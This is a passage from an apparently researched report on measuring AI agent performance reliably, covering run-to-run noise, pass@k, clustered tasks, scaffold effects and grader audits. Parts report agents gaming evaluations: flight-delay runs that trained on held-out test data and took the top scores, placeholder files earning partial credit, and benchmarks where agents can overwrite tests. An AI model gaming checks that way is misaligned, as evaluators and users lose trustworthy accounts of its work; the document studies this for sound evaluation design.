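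Some teams care about only one task. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) studied this case in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, using 584 runs of one machine-learning task. The agent must improve a working program that predicts whether a flight will leave at least 15 minutes late. The score is the AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one, measured on a million flights that the agent never sees. The original program scores 0.7148.

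The main experiment ran each of the six combinations of three scaffolds and two models 52 times. Among runs that obeyed the data rules, the averages of the six combinations were at most 0.0095 apart. The median standard deviation across identical runs was larger, at 0.0107. In comparisons of three-run averages, the weaker combination came out ahead in 28% to 44% of the possible draws.

To detect a gap between two agents on a single task 80% of the time, each agent needs about this many runs, where s is the standard deviation between runs:

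runs per agent = 16 × (s/gap)²

The 16 is 2 × 2.80², rounded up. The factor of 2 is there because both averages are noisy. The next table gives the results for their data.

| Comparison | Gap in AUC | Runs needed per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade from GLM-5.3 Flash to the larger GLM-5.3 | 0.0091 | 21 |
| Two agents that both use GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 39 |
| Two agents that both use GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 113 |

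The last two rows use the widest gap between any two of the three scaffolds, so other pairs would need even more runs.

Hundreds of runs on one task measure performance only on that task. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the same programs on flights from the following year, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the original. The larger model's advantage shrank from 0.87 to 0.44 standard deviations, so detecting it would take about 83 runs per agent instead of 21. A different engineering job could change the results far more than a different year of flights did.

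Identical runs can differ widely on other jobs too. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) collected more than 18,000 runs on four scientific tasks, with many combinations of model, time limit and instructions. About 54% of the variance in scores came from differences between runs of the same combination. Their data can describe those four tasks in great detail, but four tasks are still a small sample of scientific work.

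### Success at least once or every time

Repeated runs can also answer questions that an average can't. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For a task with success rate p, they are:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Suppose two agents both have an average success rate of 50%. The first always passes the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, while the second has a 50% chance of passing each task on each run. With three runs, the first agent has a pass@3 (the chance that at least one run passes) of 50% and a pass^3 (the chance that all three pass) of 50%. The second has a pass@3 of 87.5% and a pass^3 of 12.5%. The overall success rate can't distinguish the two agents, so an evaluator has to calculate these measures for each task and then average them.

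The true p for a task is unknown, and substituting the observed rate makes pass^k too high on average. If c of N runs succeeded, the standard estimates instead consider every possible choice of k runs from the N:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(N − c, k)/C(N, k)

pass^k ≈ C(c, k)/C(N, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With three successes in five runs, only one of the ten possible sets of three runs is all successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 10%. Cubing the observed success rate would instead give 0.6³, or 21.6%.

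The two measures can differ widely on real benchmarks. Bjarnason and colleagues tested DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold on SWE-bench Verified. It passed 34.4% of the tasks on a single try, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar gap for a GPT-4 agent run six times on SWE-bench Lite. The agent scored between 17.3% and 18.7% on each run but solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once.

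A higher single-run success rate may not bring a higher pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after extra training on about 500 simulated business tasks. Its single-run success rate rose by between 4 and 15 points in all five business areas. At pass@5 the difference was no longer significant, and at pass@20 the two versions scored almost the same. The training seems to have made the agent more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, with little effect on which tasks it could solve at all.

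A high pass@k is useful only if the user can tell which attempt succeeded. On a benchmark the grader identifies the successful attempt, but on a live project somebody needs a simulator, a set of checks or the time to review every design.

In the flight-delay study, the agents had a separate set of labelled flights for testing their programs, and choosing whichever of three attempts scored best on that set raised the median AUC by 0.0081. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rejected attempts that broke the data rules first, because choosing by score alone would have been risky. Ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment had broken those rules, for example by training on the flights meant for testing, and those ten included the seven highest scores.

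## How do shared sources and scaffolds change what a score means?

Tasks from the same project or template tend to succeed or fail together, so a benchmark can contain much less information than its number of tasks suggests. The loss is probably modest for PLE, but 100 variations on ten templates may provide little more information than 13 independent tasks. The scaffold has a similar effect, because every task in an evaluation usually runs in the same one. Adding more tasks of the same kind can't show whether a different model would have scored higher in another scaffold.

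### The design effect

If four tasks use the same project folder, an agent that mistakes an outdated drawing in it for the current one may fail all four because of one error. Four tasks from four different projects would give the agent four separate chances to make or avoid such errors.

To see how much precision this costs, treat each task score as the sum of three parts: the agent's overall average, a deviation that all tasks from the same source share, and a deviation that belongs to the task alone. The two deviations have variances σ_source² and σ_within². If a benchmark has J sources with m tasks each, the average score has:

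variance = σ_source²/J + σ_within²/(Jm)

More tasks per source shrink only the second term. Now let σ² be the total variance of a task score, and let ρ be the share of it that lies between sources:

ρ = σ_source²/(σ_source² + σ_within²)

Then σ_source² is ρσ² and σ_within² is (1 − ρ)σ². With n = Jm tasks in total, the formula becomes:

variance = σ²/n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The first factor is the variance for n independent tasks. The second is the design effect. Survey researchers have used it for decades because people in the same village or school also tend to resemble each other. The design effect is 1 when ρ is 0, so sharing a source does not increase the variance, and it is m when ρ is 1, so each source counts as a single task. Dividing n by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would be equally informative.

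The 44 PLE tasks that engineers wrote alone share 12 projects, an average of 3.67 tasks per project. If the correlation between scores on tasks from the same project (ρ) is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 2.67 × 0.1 = 1.27, so the 44 tasks are equivalent to about 35 independent ones. The other 41 tasks each have their own project. The full set of 85 is therefore equivalent to about 75 independent tasks, and the standard error is about 7% larger than the formula for independent tasks gives.

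The 0.1 is an assumption, so the table shows how the result changes with ρ for several engineering and research benchmarks. The lowest and highest values are close to estimates from software repositories and from school maths templates.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Sources | Worth at ρ = 0.04 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLE, tasks by engineers alone | 44 | 12 projects | 40 | 35 | 24 | 15 |
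| *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* | 50 | 17 designers | 46 | 42 | 32 | 21 |
| InnovatorBench | 20 | 14 papers | 20 | 19 | 18 | 15 |
| ExtFoamBench | 100 | 10 problem families | 74 | 53 | 27 | 13 |

These figures assume that every source supplies the same number of tasks. An uneven split reduces the effective sample size further. If eight of PLE's projects had two tasks each and the other four had seven each, the 44 tasks would be equivalent to 31 independent tasks instead of 35 at a ρ of 0.1.

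Reusing a project can still be a sensible economy, since building a new one takes extra work. If a new project costs C and each task in it costs c, the most precise benchmark for a given budget has this many tasks per project:

m = √((C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

If ρ is 0.1 and a project costs 1.5 times as much as a task, the best number of tasks per project is 3.7, which is what PLE has. If ρ is 0.5, the best number falls to 1.2, so almost every task should have its own project.

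### How much precision do shared sources cost in practice?

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the loss on two benchmarks. One was GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems made from templates, each of which produces many versions of the same problem. Qiu ran one small maths model on it, repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems, and recorded how much the average score varied between sets. Every set had the same mix of difficulty levels, but the number of templates differed.

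| Templates × versions | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of ordinary 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% |

The ordinary intervals were 13 to 14 points wide in every row, because their formula counts problems, not templates. With ten templates, the intervals excluded the correct score about half the time. Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance, so a model that could solve one version of a template could usually solve the others. With that much variance from templates, going from five to ten versions per template reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

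The loss on SWE-bench Verified was much smaller. Qiu used the published results of 129 agents and drew sets of 40 tasks. The score had a standard deviation of 7.1 points across random sets and 9.0 across sets with 20 tasks from each of two repositories, so 40 tasks from two repositories were worth about 26 random ones. The median ρ was only about 0.03, since one repository contains many kinds of software problem. The score varied slightly less with five tasks from each of eight repositories than with random tasks, because only ten repositories were large enough to use and each set covered most of them.

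PLE's shared projects are probably closer to repositories than to templates, because the tasks in a project can involve different jobs. ExtFoamBench has ten versions of each flow problem, so it looks more like GSM-Symbolic. If its ρ were as high as 0.74, its 100 tasks would count as only 13 independent tasks. An engineer would need this correction to draw conclusions about flow simulation in general, but not about those ten families alone.

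Shared sources may be less of a problem when an evaluator compares two agents. When Qiu adjusted for the difficulty of the SWE-bench tasks, the median ρ fell to 0.012, so most of the repository effect came from some repositories having harder tasks. A paired comparison cancels much of this effect, but it doesn't cancel the part that arises when one agent is unusually good at a certain kind of project.

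### Getting the correction from earlier results

The usual remedy is a clustered standard error, which Miller recommends for questions about the same text. The calculation takes every pair of tasks from the same source, multiplies their deviations from the overall average, sums these products, divides by the square of the number of tasks, and adds the result to the ordinary variance of the average. If tasks from one source tend to score above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

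This works badly with few sources, because an evaluator needs many sources to estimate how much they differ. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, neither ordinary nor clustered normal intervals reached the intended coverage on small sets. Resampling whole sources has the same weakness. When Qiu tried this on 40 SWE-bench tasks, the 95% intervals covered the correct score 91% of the time with eight repositories, 82% with four and 53% with two. With one repository, every resample contained the same 40 tasks, so the interval had zero width and coverage was 0%.

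Bowyer and colleagues got correct coverage with a Bayesian model in which every source has its own success rate. But they simulated the data from the model's own assumptions, which favour strong clustering. Their prior gives a ρ below 0.1 a probability of about one in 8,000. On a small set of tasks from a benchmark like SWE-bench Verified, the resulting intervals could be much too wide. An evaluator who uses this model should first change the prior to one that allows small values of ρ.

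Qiu instead estimated ρ from results outside the small set. Other agents have attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and their results show how much the repositories differ. Qiu used the results of ten of these agents, picked at random, to predict how much the other 119 agents' scores would vary. For two or more repositories, the prediction was within 3% of the median measured ratio, and three agents were almost enough to make it. On GSM-Symbolic, Qiu used a pilot with templates from 15 other questions to predict that going from 100 templates to ten would multiply the standard deviation by 3.49. The measured figure was 3.52. These are medians over 20 random splits, and individual predictions were off by as much as 16%.

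The simple design effect would have predicted 2.77 instead of 3.49. The two differ because Qiu was estimating the score on a limited pool of templates. A set that already contains 30 of the 40 hardest templates leaves only ten unknown, which makes the score unusually precise. Adjusting for the limited pool makes sense when a team runs part of a benchmark to estimate the result on all of it, but not when the team wants to know how an agent would do on engineering projects outside the benchmark.

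A team with an estimate of ρ can multiply the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). For ten templates with ten versions each, the correction raised the standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. The wider intervals contained the true value between 93% and 98% of the time on both benchmarks.

The correction failed for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 runs succeeds. Coverage was only 76% with ten templates and 85% with 20. Qiu suspects the pilots were too small to estimate ρ for this measure. Planning for a single repository was also unreliable, since the predicted variation was between 9% too low and 42% too high in most trials. ρ also differs between agents, from 0.007 to 0.073 for most of those on SWE-bench Verified, so a prediction based on other agents fits a typical new agent better than an unusual one.

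The design effect formula can also fit well when shared sources aren't causing the extra variation. Qiu sorted the problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems with no known sources, into 35 groups by subject and difficulty, then treated each group as a source. The formula predicted 3.14 times the baseline variation, fairly close to the measured 2.87. But the extra variation arose because some sets happened to contain more problems from hard groups, and it disappeared when every set had the same mix.

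Something similar could happen on PLE. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code scored 69.9% on civil engineering tasks and 40.5% on mechanical engineering tasks. If most projects belong to one discipline, a ρ calculated by project would include this gap, even though the gap wouldn't be a problem for a benchmark with a fixed mix of disciplines.

### Does a score describe the model or the whole system?

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed about 31,000 runs from 22 benchmarks to study whether rankings would hold if the tasks or scaffold changed. Most of the runs, and the figures for individual benchmarks, come from the nine benchmarks in Kapoor and Stroebl's leaderboard, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. A model at two reasoning levels counts as two models.

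Their method is generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for tests scored by several examiners. It divides the variation in scores into parts that belong to the models, the tasks, the scaffolds and the combinations of these. The evaluator then decides which parts are signal and which are noise:

reliability = signal variance/(signal variance + noise variance)

A reliability of 0.8 means that 80% of the variance in the observed results reflects the differences the evaluator wants to measure.

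For a ranking of models, the signal is σ_M², the variance in how good the models are on average across tasks and scaffolds. With n tasks and s scaffolds:

reliability = σ_M²/(σ_M² + σ_MT²/n + σ_MS²/s + σ_e²/(ns))

σ_MT² measures how much the models' relative performance varies from task to task, and σ_MS² measures how much it varies from scaffold to scaffold. Everything else, including noise between runs, goes into σ_e². The formula omits task difficulty because a hard task lowers every model's score without changing the models' order.

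As the number of tasks n grows, two of the three noise terms shrink toward zero, but σ_MS²/s remains, where s is the number of scaffolds. If σ_MS² is as large as σ_M² and the benchmark uses one scaffold, reliability cannot exceed 0.5, however many tasks there are. A second scaffold would raise the limit to 0.67.

A ranking of complete systems compares models together with their scaffolds, so the scaffold's contribution counts as signal. Every remaining noise term is divided by n, the number of tasks, so adding tasks can shrink the noise toward zero. The next table shows the results for both kinds of ranking.

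| Benchmark | Kind of work | Tasks | Ranking systems | Ranking models | Ranking models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing published results | 45 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 65 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | Data analysis in science | 102 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| tau-bench Airline | Customer service | 50 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
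| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Software repair | 50 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | Competitive programming | 307 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| GAIA | General assistance | 165 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | Web research | 33 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Web navigation | 300 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

All nine benchmarks rank systems reliably, with values from 0.935 to 0.994. The values for ranking models range from 0.148 to 0.841, and adding unlimited similar tasks would raise them by at most 0.097. The number of tasks is a poor guide to how well a benchmark ranks models, because the best has 45 tasks and the worst has 300.

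A benchmark with high reliability for systems may still be unable to separate two close leaders, because reliability depends on how widely the competitors differ, and these leaderboards include very weak systems. If the systems' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and the reliability is 0.95, the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 4.6 points. A lead of 3 points is then weak evidence that the leading system is better.

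A benchmark can also rank systems reliably but give unreliable scores. If it happens to contain hard tasks, every system scores lower but the order may stay the same. When Hardy and colleagues counted these shared shifts as noise, reliability for models was lower on all nine benchmarks and close to zero on several. A company that requires a certain score, such as 70%, before it uses an agent needs this stricter kind of reliability.

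Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models on the same tasks. Their estimates ranged from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. The evidence for individual benchmarks is weak because each had only two or three scaffolds, usually including one general-purpose scaffold and one built for that benchmark. The case for testing more than one scaffold is strong, but these data are too limited to estimate precisely how much the choice matters on any one benchmark.

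### Spreading the tasks over several benchmarks

A benchmark can also act as a shared source. Some models do particularly well on one benchmark, and adding more tasks from it only measures that advantage more precisely. Hardy and colleagues projected that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks would raise the reliability of model rankings from about 0.44 to 0.75.

The table uses their published estimates to show where the gain comes from. It compares 450 tasks from one benchmark with 50 from each of nine benchmarks, all in a single scaffold. The variances are on a log-odds scale.

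| Part of the variance | One benchmark | Nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting differences between models (the signal) | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Models suited to a benchmark | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Models suited to a scaffold | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Models suited to a scaffold on one benchmark | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Models suited to a task, and remaining noise | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Reliability | 0.46 | 0.75 |

The noise from individual tasks is already tiny at 450 tasks, so adding more would barely help. With nine benchmarks, the largest remaining source of noise is the scaffold. Splitting the same 450 runs per model between two scaffolds, with 25 tasks per benchmark in each, would raise reliability to about 0.83. This figure is rough because the estimate of how much scores depend on how well a scaffold suits a model is very uncertain.

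Spreading tasks across benchmarks also saves money. Running all nine benchmarks in full cost more than $47,000. According to Hardy and colleagues, about 14 tasks from each would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144. They also repeatedly drew 15 tasks per benchmark and compared each resulting ranking of models with the full one. The rank correlation averaged 0.93, but the same model came first only 83% of the time. As in Huang's replays, this agreement is inflated because the sampled tasks also count toward the full ranking.

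A separate analysis of 13 benchmarks from Harbor-Index, a collection of difficult agent tasks, showed the same pattern. Hardy and colleagues also ranked models after adjusting for tasks, scaffolds and benchmarks, and compared that ranking with four outside benchmarks. The adjusted ranking agreed better with all four than a simple average of scores did, but three of the comparisons included only six or seven models, and none of the improvements was statistically significant.

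These results concern models' general ability as agents. A firm that designs drainage systems would learn little from airline customer service tasks, even if those tasks made the overall ranking more reliable. Ten tasks from each of several engineering benchmarks would probably support a claim about engineering in general better than 100 tasks from one benchmark. Nobody has yet measured how large that gain would be.

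### When the model matters more than the scaffold

On PLE, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of scaffold. Han and colleagues found a gap of about 50 points between the best and worst models. The gap between a given model's best and worst scaffolds ranged from 0.7 to 12.1 points, with a median of 3.0.

Twelve of the 14 models ran in all seven scaffolds. Claude Opus 5.5 came first and Claude Sonnet 5.5 second in every scaffold, but the order below them depended on the scaffold. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Gemini 4 Argon in four scaffolds and lower in three. Gemini 4 Argon scored 43.2% in Claude Code but 31.1% in OpenHands, where it also fell behind Claude Fable 5. No scaffold was best for every model.

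If we treat the 85 tasks as fixed, the generalizability formula can summarise these scores. A ranking from one scaffold has a reliability of about 0.99 for all 12 models, but only about 0.78 for the best four. Both calculations use the same scaffolds, but the top four models' scores are much closer together, so scaffold effects can change their order more easily.

The choice of models and scaffolds explains part of the difference between PLE's results and those of Hardy and colleagues. PLE's models range from Llama 4 Maverick, which scored below 1% in every scaffold, to Claude Opus 5.5, which scored about 50%. Its seven scaffolds are all general-purpose tools, whereas the older leaderboard often compared a general scaffold with a specialised one. A scaffold made for building design might change PLE's scores much more than these seven did.

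Other parts of the setup can affect an agent's score more than its language model does. Wiedmann and colleagues studied four scientific tasks in which an agent had to find and operate a specialised model, such as one that estimates the distance of galaxies from images. Some agents received only the task, while others were also told which specialised model to use, how to run it, or the complete procedure. On the three tasks where the specialised model was better than the agent's own language model, this information affected the score more than the size of the language model did.

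Those language models were three sizes from the same family, so they differed less from one another than the models on PLE did. The order also changed with a different model, Claude Sonnet 5, for which the time limit had the largest effect and information the second largest. An engineering firm comparing agents should therefore give each one the information and time it would have in actual use.

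## Can the grading be trusted when each task counts for so much?

On a benchmark of 20 pass/fail tasks, one wrong verdict moves the score by five percentage points. Audits of well-known agent benchmarks have found much larger grading errors, which no confidence interval would reveal. But a team with only a few dozen tasks can check every grader by hand. Even a grader that makes no mistakes may test less than an engineer would require before signing off on the work.

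### What a wrong verdict costs

Small sets are more exposed to a single mistake, but a steady error rate does the same damage at any size.

The damage depends on the direction of the errors. If a grader rejects a share f of correct deliverables and accepts a share g of incorrect ones, an agent with a true pass rate p has this expected score:

expected score = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

If a grader passes 5% of wrong deliverables and fails 5% of correct ones, an agent with a true pass rate of 50% still scores 50% because the errors cancel, but an agent with a true pass rate of 5% scores 9.5%, almost twice its true rate. False passes therefore matter most on hard benchmarks, where most deliverables are wrong.

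Grading errors also shrink the measured gap between two agents to 1 − f − g times its true size. If both error rates are 10%, a true lead of 10 points is measured as 8, and detecting it takes about 1.6 times as many tasks. Repeated runs don't help when the fault is in the task's grader, because the grader makes the same mistake every time.

Small task sets are easier to check. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems for that benchmark, for a total of more than 5,000 reviews. Reviewing 20 tasks the same way takes 60 reviews. A team can also read everything an agent delivers, since three runs on 20 tasks produce only 60 deliverables.

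### Tolerances, simulators and rubrics

The simplest grader compares one number with a reference value. FEABench accepts an answer within 10% of the target if a language model has confirmed that the number is the requested quantity and not a software default. Both checks still passed COMSOL's default temperature of 20°C, which is 9.3% above the correct 18.3°C.

A stricter limit would have caught this, but Mudur and colleagues warn that it could also reject sound solutions that differ slightly in their numerical settings. The percentage error also depends on the temperature unit. In kelvin, the same error is 0.6%, and a 10% tolerance would accept anything from −11°C to 47°C. A better tolerance would be based on how much correct solutions differ from one another, for example when an expert repeats the calculation with a finer mesh.

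EngDesign's simulators measure, for example, how quickly a controller settles a system and how far the system overshoots. The grader returns a pass or fail, a score from 0 to 100 and a log. For each task, Guo and colleagues also required two reviews, the second by faculty experts in the field, and a reference design that meets every requirement. But the grader can't detect problems that the simulation leaves out. For example, a controller might pass even if it only works with a valve that moves faster than any real one can.

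Rubrics can cover almost anything an engineer would look for, including the reasoning in a memo, but they are weaker at measuring how good a design is. Han and colleagues describe two wire schedules that both pass every code check, although one costs over 20% more to install. For 37 of the PLE tasks that agents helped to build, the grader therefore combines a list of constraints with a safety gate and a measure of cost or performance.

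### How PLE scores a design

On those 37 tasks, each item in the deliverable gets this score:

s = 0.4p + 0.6GO′

Here p is the fraction of constraints that the design meets. G is 1 if the design meets every hard constraint (those on safety and feasibility) and 0 otherwise. O′ measures the design's quality from 0 to 1. The task's score is the average over its items.

If the task is to find the cheapest compliant design, the grader divides a proven lower limit on the cost by the cost of the agent's design. This ratio is O. The grader then compares it with O_naive, the same ratio for a simple design that meets the constraints but that nobody has optimised:

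O′ = (O − O_naive)/(1 − O_naive)

A negative result counts as 0.

Suppose a cable-sizing task has 30 constraints, no compliant design can cost less than $80,000, and the naive design costs $160,000, so O_naive is 0.5. One agent submits a $90,000 design with an undersized cable, which violates a hard constraint. The design meets the other 29 constraints, but G is 0, so its low cost adds nothing to the score, which is 0.4 × 29/30 = 38.7%.

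Another agent meets all 30 constraints with a design that costs $140,000. O is 80,000/140,000 = 0.571, so O′ is (0.571 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.143. The score is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.143 = 48.6%. The table adds two other designs.

| Design | Constraints met | Every hard constraint met? | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap but unsafe | 29 of 30 | No | $90,000 | 38.7% |
| Naive | 30 of 30 | Yes | $160,000 | 40.0% |
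| Safe but costly | 30 of 30 | Yes | $140,000 | 48.6% |
| Safe and cheap | 30 of 30 | Yes | $90,000 | 86.7% |

The gate removes any reward for saving money at the expense of safety. But the unsafe design still scores only 1.3 points less than the naive one, even though a client could build only the naive one.

On PLE, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code meets an average of 91% of the constraints on each deliverable item, which is worth about 36 points. Its average on all the tasks built with agents is 48.0%, so roughly three quarters of that score comes from meeting constraints. The split is approximate because four of these tasks use other graders. But only 41.3% of the items meet every hard constraint. A reader who takes 48% to mean that about half the designs are usable would be too optimistic, and would also miss that many of the usable ones cost more than they need to.

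### What partial credit adds, and what its weights assume

Partial credit can separate agents that would score about the same under pass/fail grading. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, four of the seven models earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs. Their partial-credit scores ranged from 32.2% to 40.0%, which let Vrdoljak and colleagues place Gemini 3.8 Flash in a tier above the other three. On EngDesign's five analogue circuit tasks, all 12 models had a pass rate of 0%, so only partial credit could rank them.

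Weighted scoring treats points as interchangeable. In PLE's cost memo, ten points for presentation count as much as the corrected subtotal, so they would make up for a wrong total. The engineer who has to sign the memo would probably not accept that.

ExpertCrowd-SWE limits such trades with two kinds of rules. A blocker caps a change's score, for example at 60%, if the change lacks an essential property. A gate sets the score to zero if the change breaks a basic condition, such as leaving the project's own tests untouched. These rules lowered the score of about one run in ten. Without them, the models would have scored 1.1 to 3.7 points higher, and their ranking would have been the same.

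The ranking can be more sensitive to the weights when agents have different strengths. Under PLE's formula, an agent that always submits the naive design scores 40.0%. A bolder agent might meet 80% of the constraints, satisfy every hard constraint on 30% of its items and reach an O′ of 0.8 on those. It would score 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 46.4%, 6.4 points ahead. If the weights were 0.6 for constraints and 0.4 for quality, the first agent would lead by 60.0% to 57.6%. Neither set of weights is wrong, so benchmark papers should publish the components separately and let readers apply the weights that suit their own work.

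### When a passing grade misleads

An AI system wrote Buildrix's scoring scripts, and each script had to give the engineer's own result a passing score. This check catches graders that reject good work but not graders that reward bad work. On the weather data task, Jiang and colleagues found nine runs that scored 50 out of 100 with placeholder files that passed the format checks. On a benchmark with eight tasks, those 50 points raise an agent's average by about 6 points, even though the agent produced no real weather data.

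A grader can also test the work properly but cover only part of what the user needs. METR, which evaluates the abilities of AI agents, compared software tests with expert judgement in a 2025 *Research Update*. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the tests written for the original human solutions in 38% of its runs, with a margin of 19 points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions, one per task, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project.

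Only four of those 15 submissions had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one, about a third of the time the original developers spent on the whole task. None of the four was acceptable without fixes, but this is weak evidence about the general rate, since the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 49%.

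A larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), gives a better estimate. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes) for 95 issues, along with 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers didn't know whether a patch came from a person or a model. They accepted only 68% of the human patches.

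To allow for this strictness, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. The adjusted rates were still 24 percentage points below the automated scores on average, and maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some had style problems, while others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the issue. The tests rarely rejected a patch wrongly. The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue.

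The adjustment is uncertain because the 68% comes from only 47 patches and has a Wilson interval of 54% to 80%. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%, but with that interval alone it could be anywhere from 43% to 63%. The models also had one attempt each and no feedback, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents could do much better. Still, the gap is large enough that it is unsafe to read a test score as the share of work a maintainer would accept.

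The gap can also differ between models. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed the tests on almost the same number of issues, 61 and 60, but METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality. Developers of an engineering benchmark could run the same experiment by asking licensed engineers which of the highest-scoring designs they would sign. More than one engineer would need to review each design, since the maintainers rejected about a third of the code their own projects had merged.

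### What audits have found

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, compiled the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. In seven, a passing grade didn't reliably mean that the agent had done the task. Seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the ability being tested, or fail despite having it. All ten had gaps in how they reported results. The researchers also used the checklist to help correct an eleventh benchmark, CVE-Bench.

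| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer, freelance software jobs | Agents can overwrite the tests | 100% possible without solving any task |
| tau-bench Airline, customer service | Doing nothing passes every task with an impossible request | 38% for an agent that does nothing |
| CVE-Bench, attacks on websites | A command counts as an attack if it merely appears in a log | 32.5 points too high |
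| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | Tests vary the numbers but not the shape of the data | 31 points too high |
| WebArena, web navigation | The grader ignores irrelevant text and accepts some empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after the benchmark's release | 28 points too low |

The first two rows show what an agent could gain from the fault, not what ordinary agents gained. Even so, the agent that does nothing scored higher on tau-bench Airline than a GPT-4o agent, which scored 35%.

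OpenAI audited two software benchmarks. One was SWE-bench Verified, from which it chose 138 problems that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), so at least 16% of the full 500 problems are faulty. The most common fault was tests that accept only one particular implementation. In one case, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which isn't named in the task description.

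OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers SWE-Bench Pro, which the company had recommended as the replacement. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4% of its 731 public tasks to be broken, and human engineers judged 34.1% to be broken. The best models pass 80.3% of the tasks, so they must be passing some of the broken ones, perhaps because the tests check too little. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

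These two benchmarks took their tests from old code changes, whereas expert benchmarks have graders written for the purpose. But expert benchmarks often select for difficulty, and agents fail broken tasks as well as hard ones. Suppose 10 of 100 candidate tasks are impossible to pass and an agent solves 80% of the other 90. If the builders keep only the tasks the agent failed, they keep 18 sound tasks and all 10 broken ones, so the share of broken tasks rises from 10% to 36%. A team that filters for difficulty therefore has to check every remaining task by hand.

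The most useful check is to give the grader deliverables whose correct score the team already knows. Every ExpertCrowd-SWE grader must give full marks to the reference solution and zero to both the untouched project and a change that only adds a comment. Many graders must also handle harder cases. They must accept a different valid solution for 35 tasks, reject a cheating one for 30, and give a low score to a lazy one for 42. A file of placeholder values would have been a good test of this kind for Buildrix. Five such deliverables for each of 20 tasks make 100 test cases, which is manageable for specialists who have already spent days on each task.

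### Language models as judges

Some criteria, such as whether a memo explains its assumptions, are hard to check with a program. ExpertCrowd-SWE gives an LLM judge only 0.85% of the total weight because of concerns about bias. PLE relies on an LLM judge for all 44 tasks that engineers wrote alone and for some criteria on 12 others.

Han and colleagues regraded 1,159 runs by Claude Opus 5.5 to see how much the choice of judge matters. The original judge, also Claude Opus 5.5, repeated 98.7% of its verdicts on a second pass and left the average unchanged. Claude Opus 5 agreed with that second pass on 95.8% of the items but raised the scores by 3.3 points, or 2.1 points over the whole benchmark. If all items had equal weight, about nine in ten of the disagreements must have favoured the agent, since an even split would have cancelled out.

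The order of the seven scaffolds did not change under Claude Opus 5, and under Gemini 4 Argon only Codex and Hermes swapped places. A judge's leniency has little effect on a comparison if it applies equally to every scaffold.

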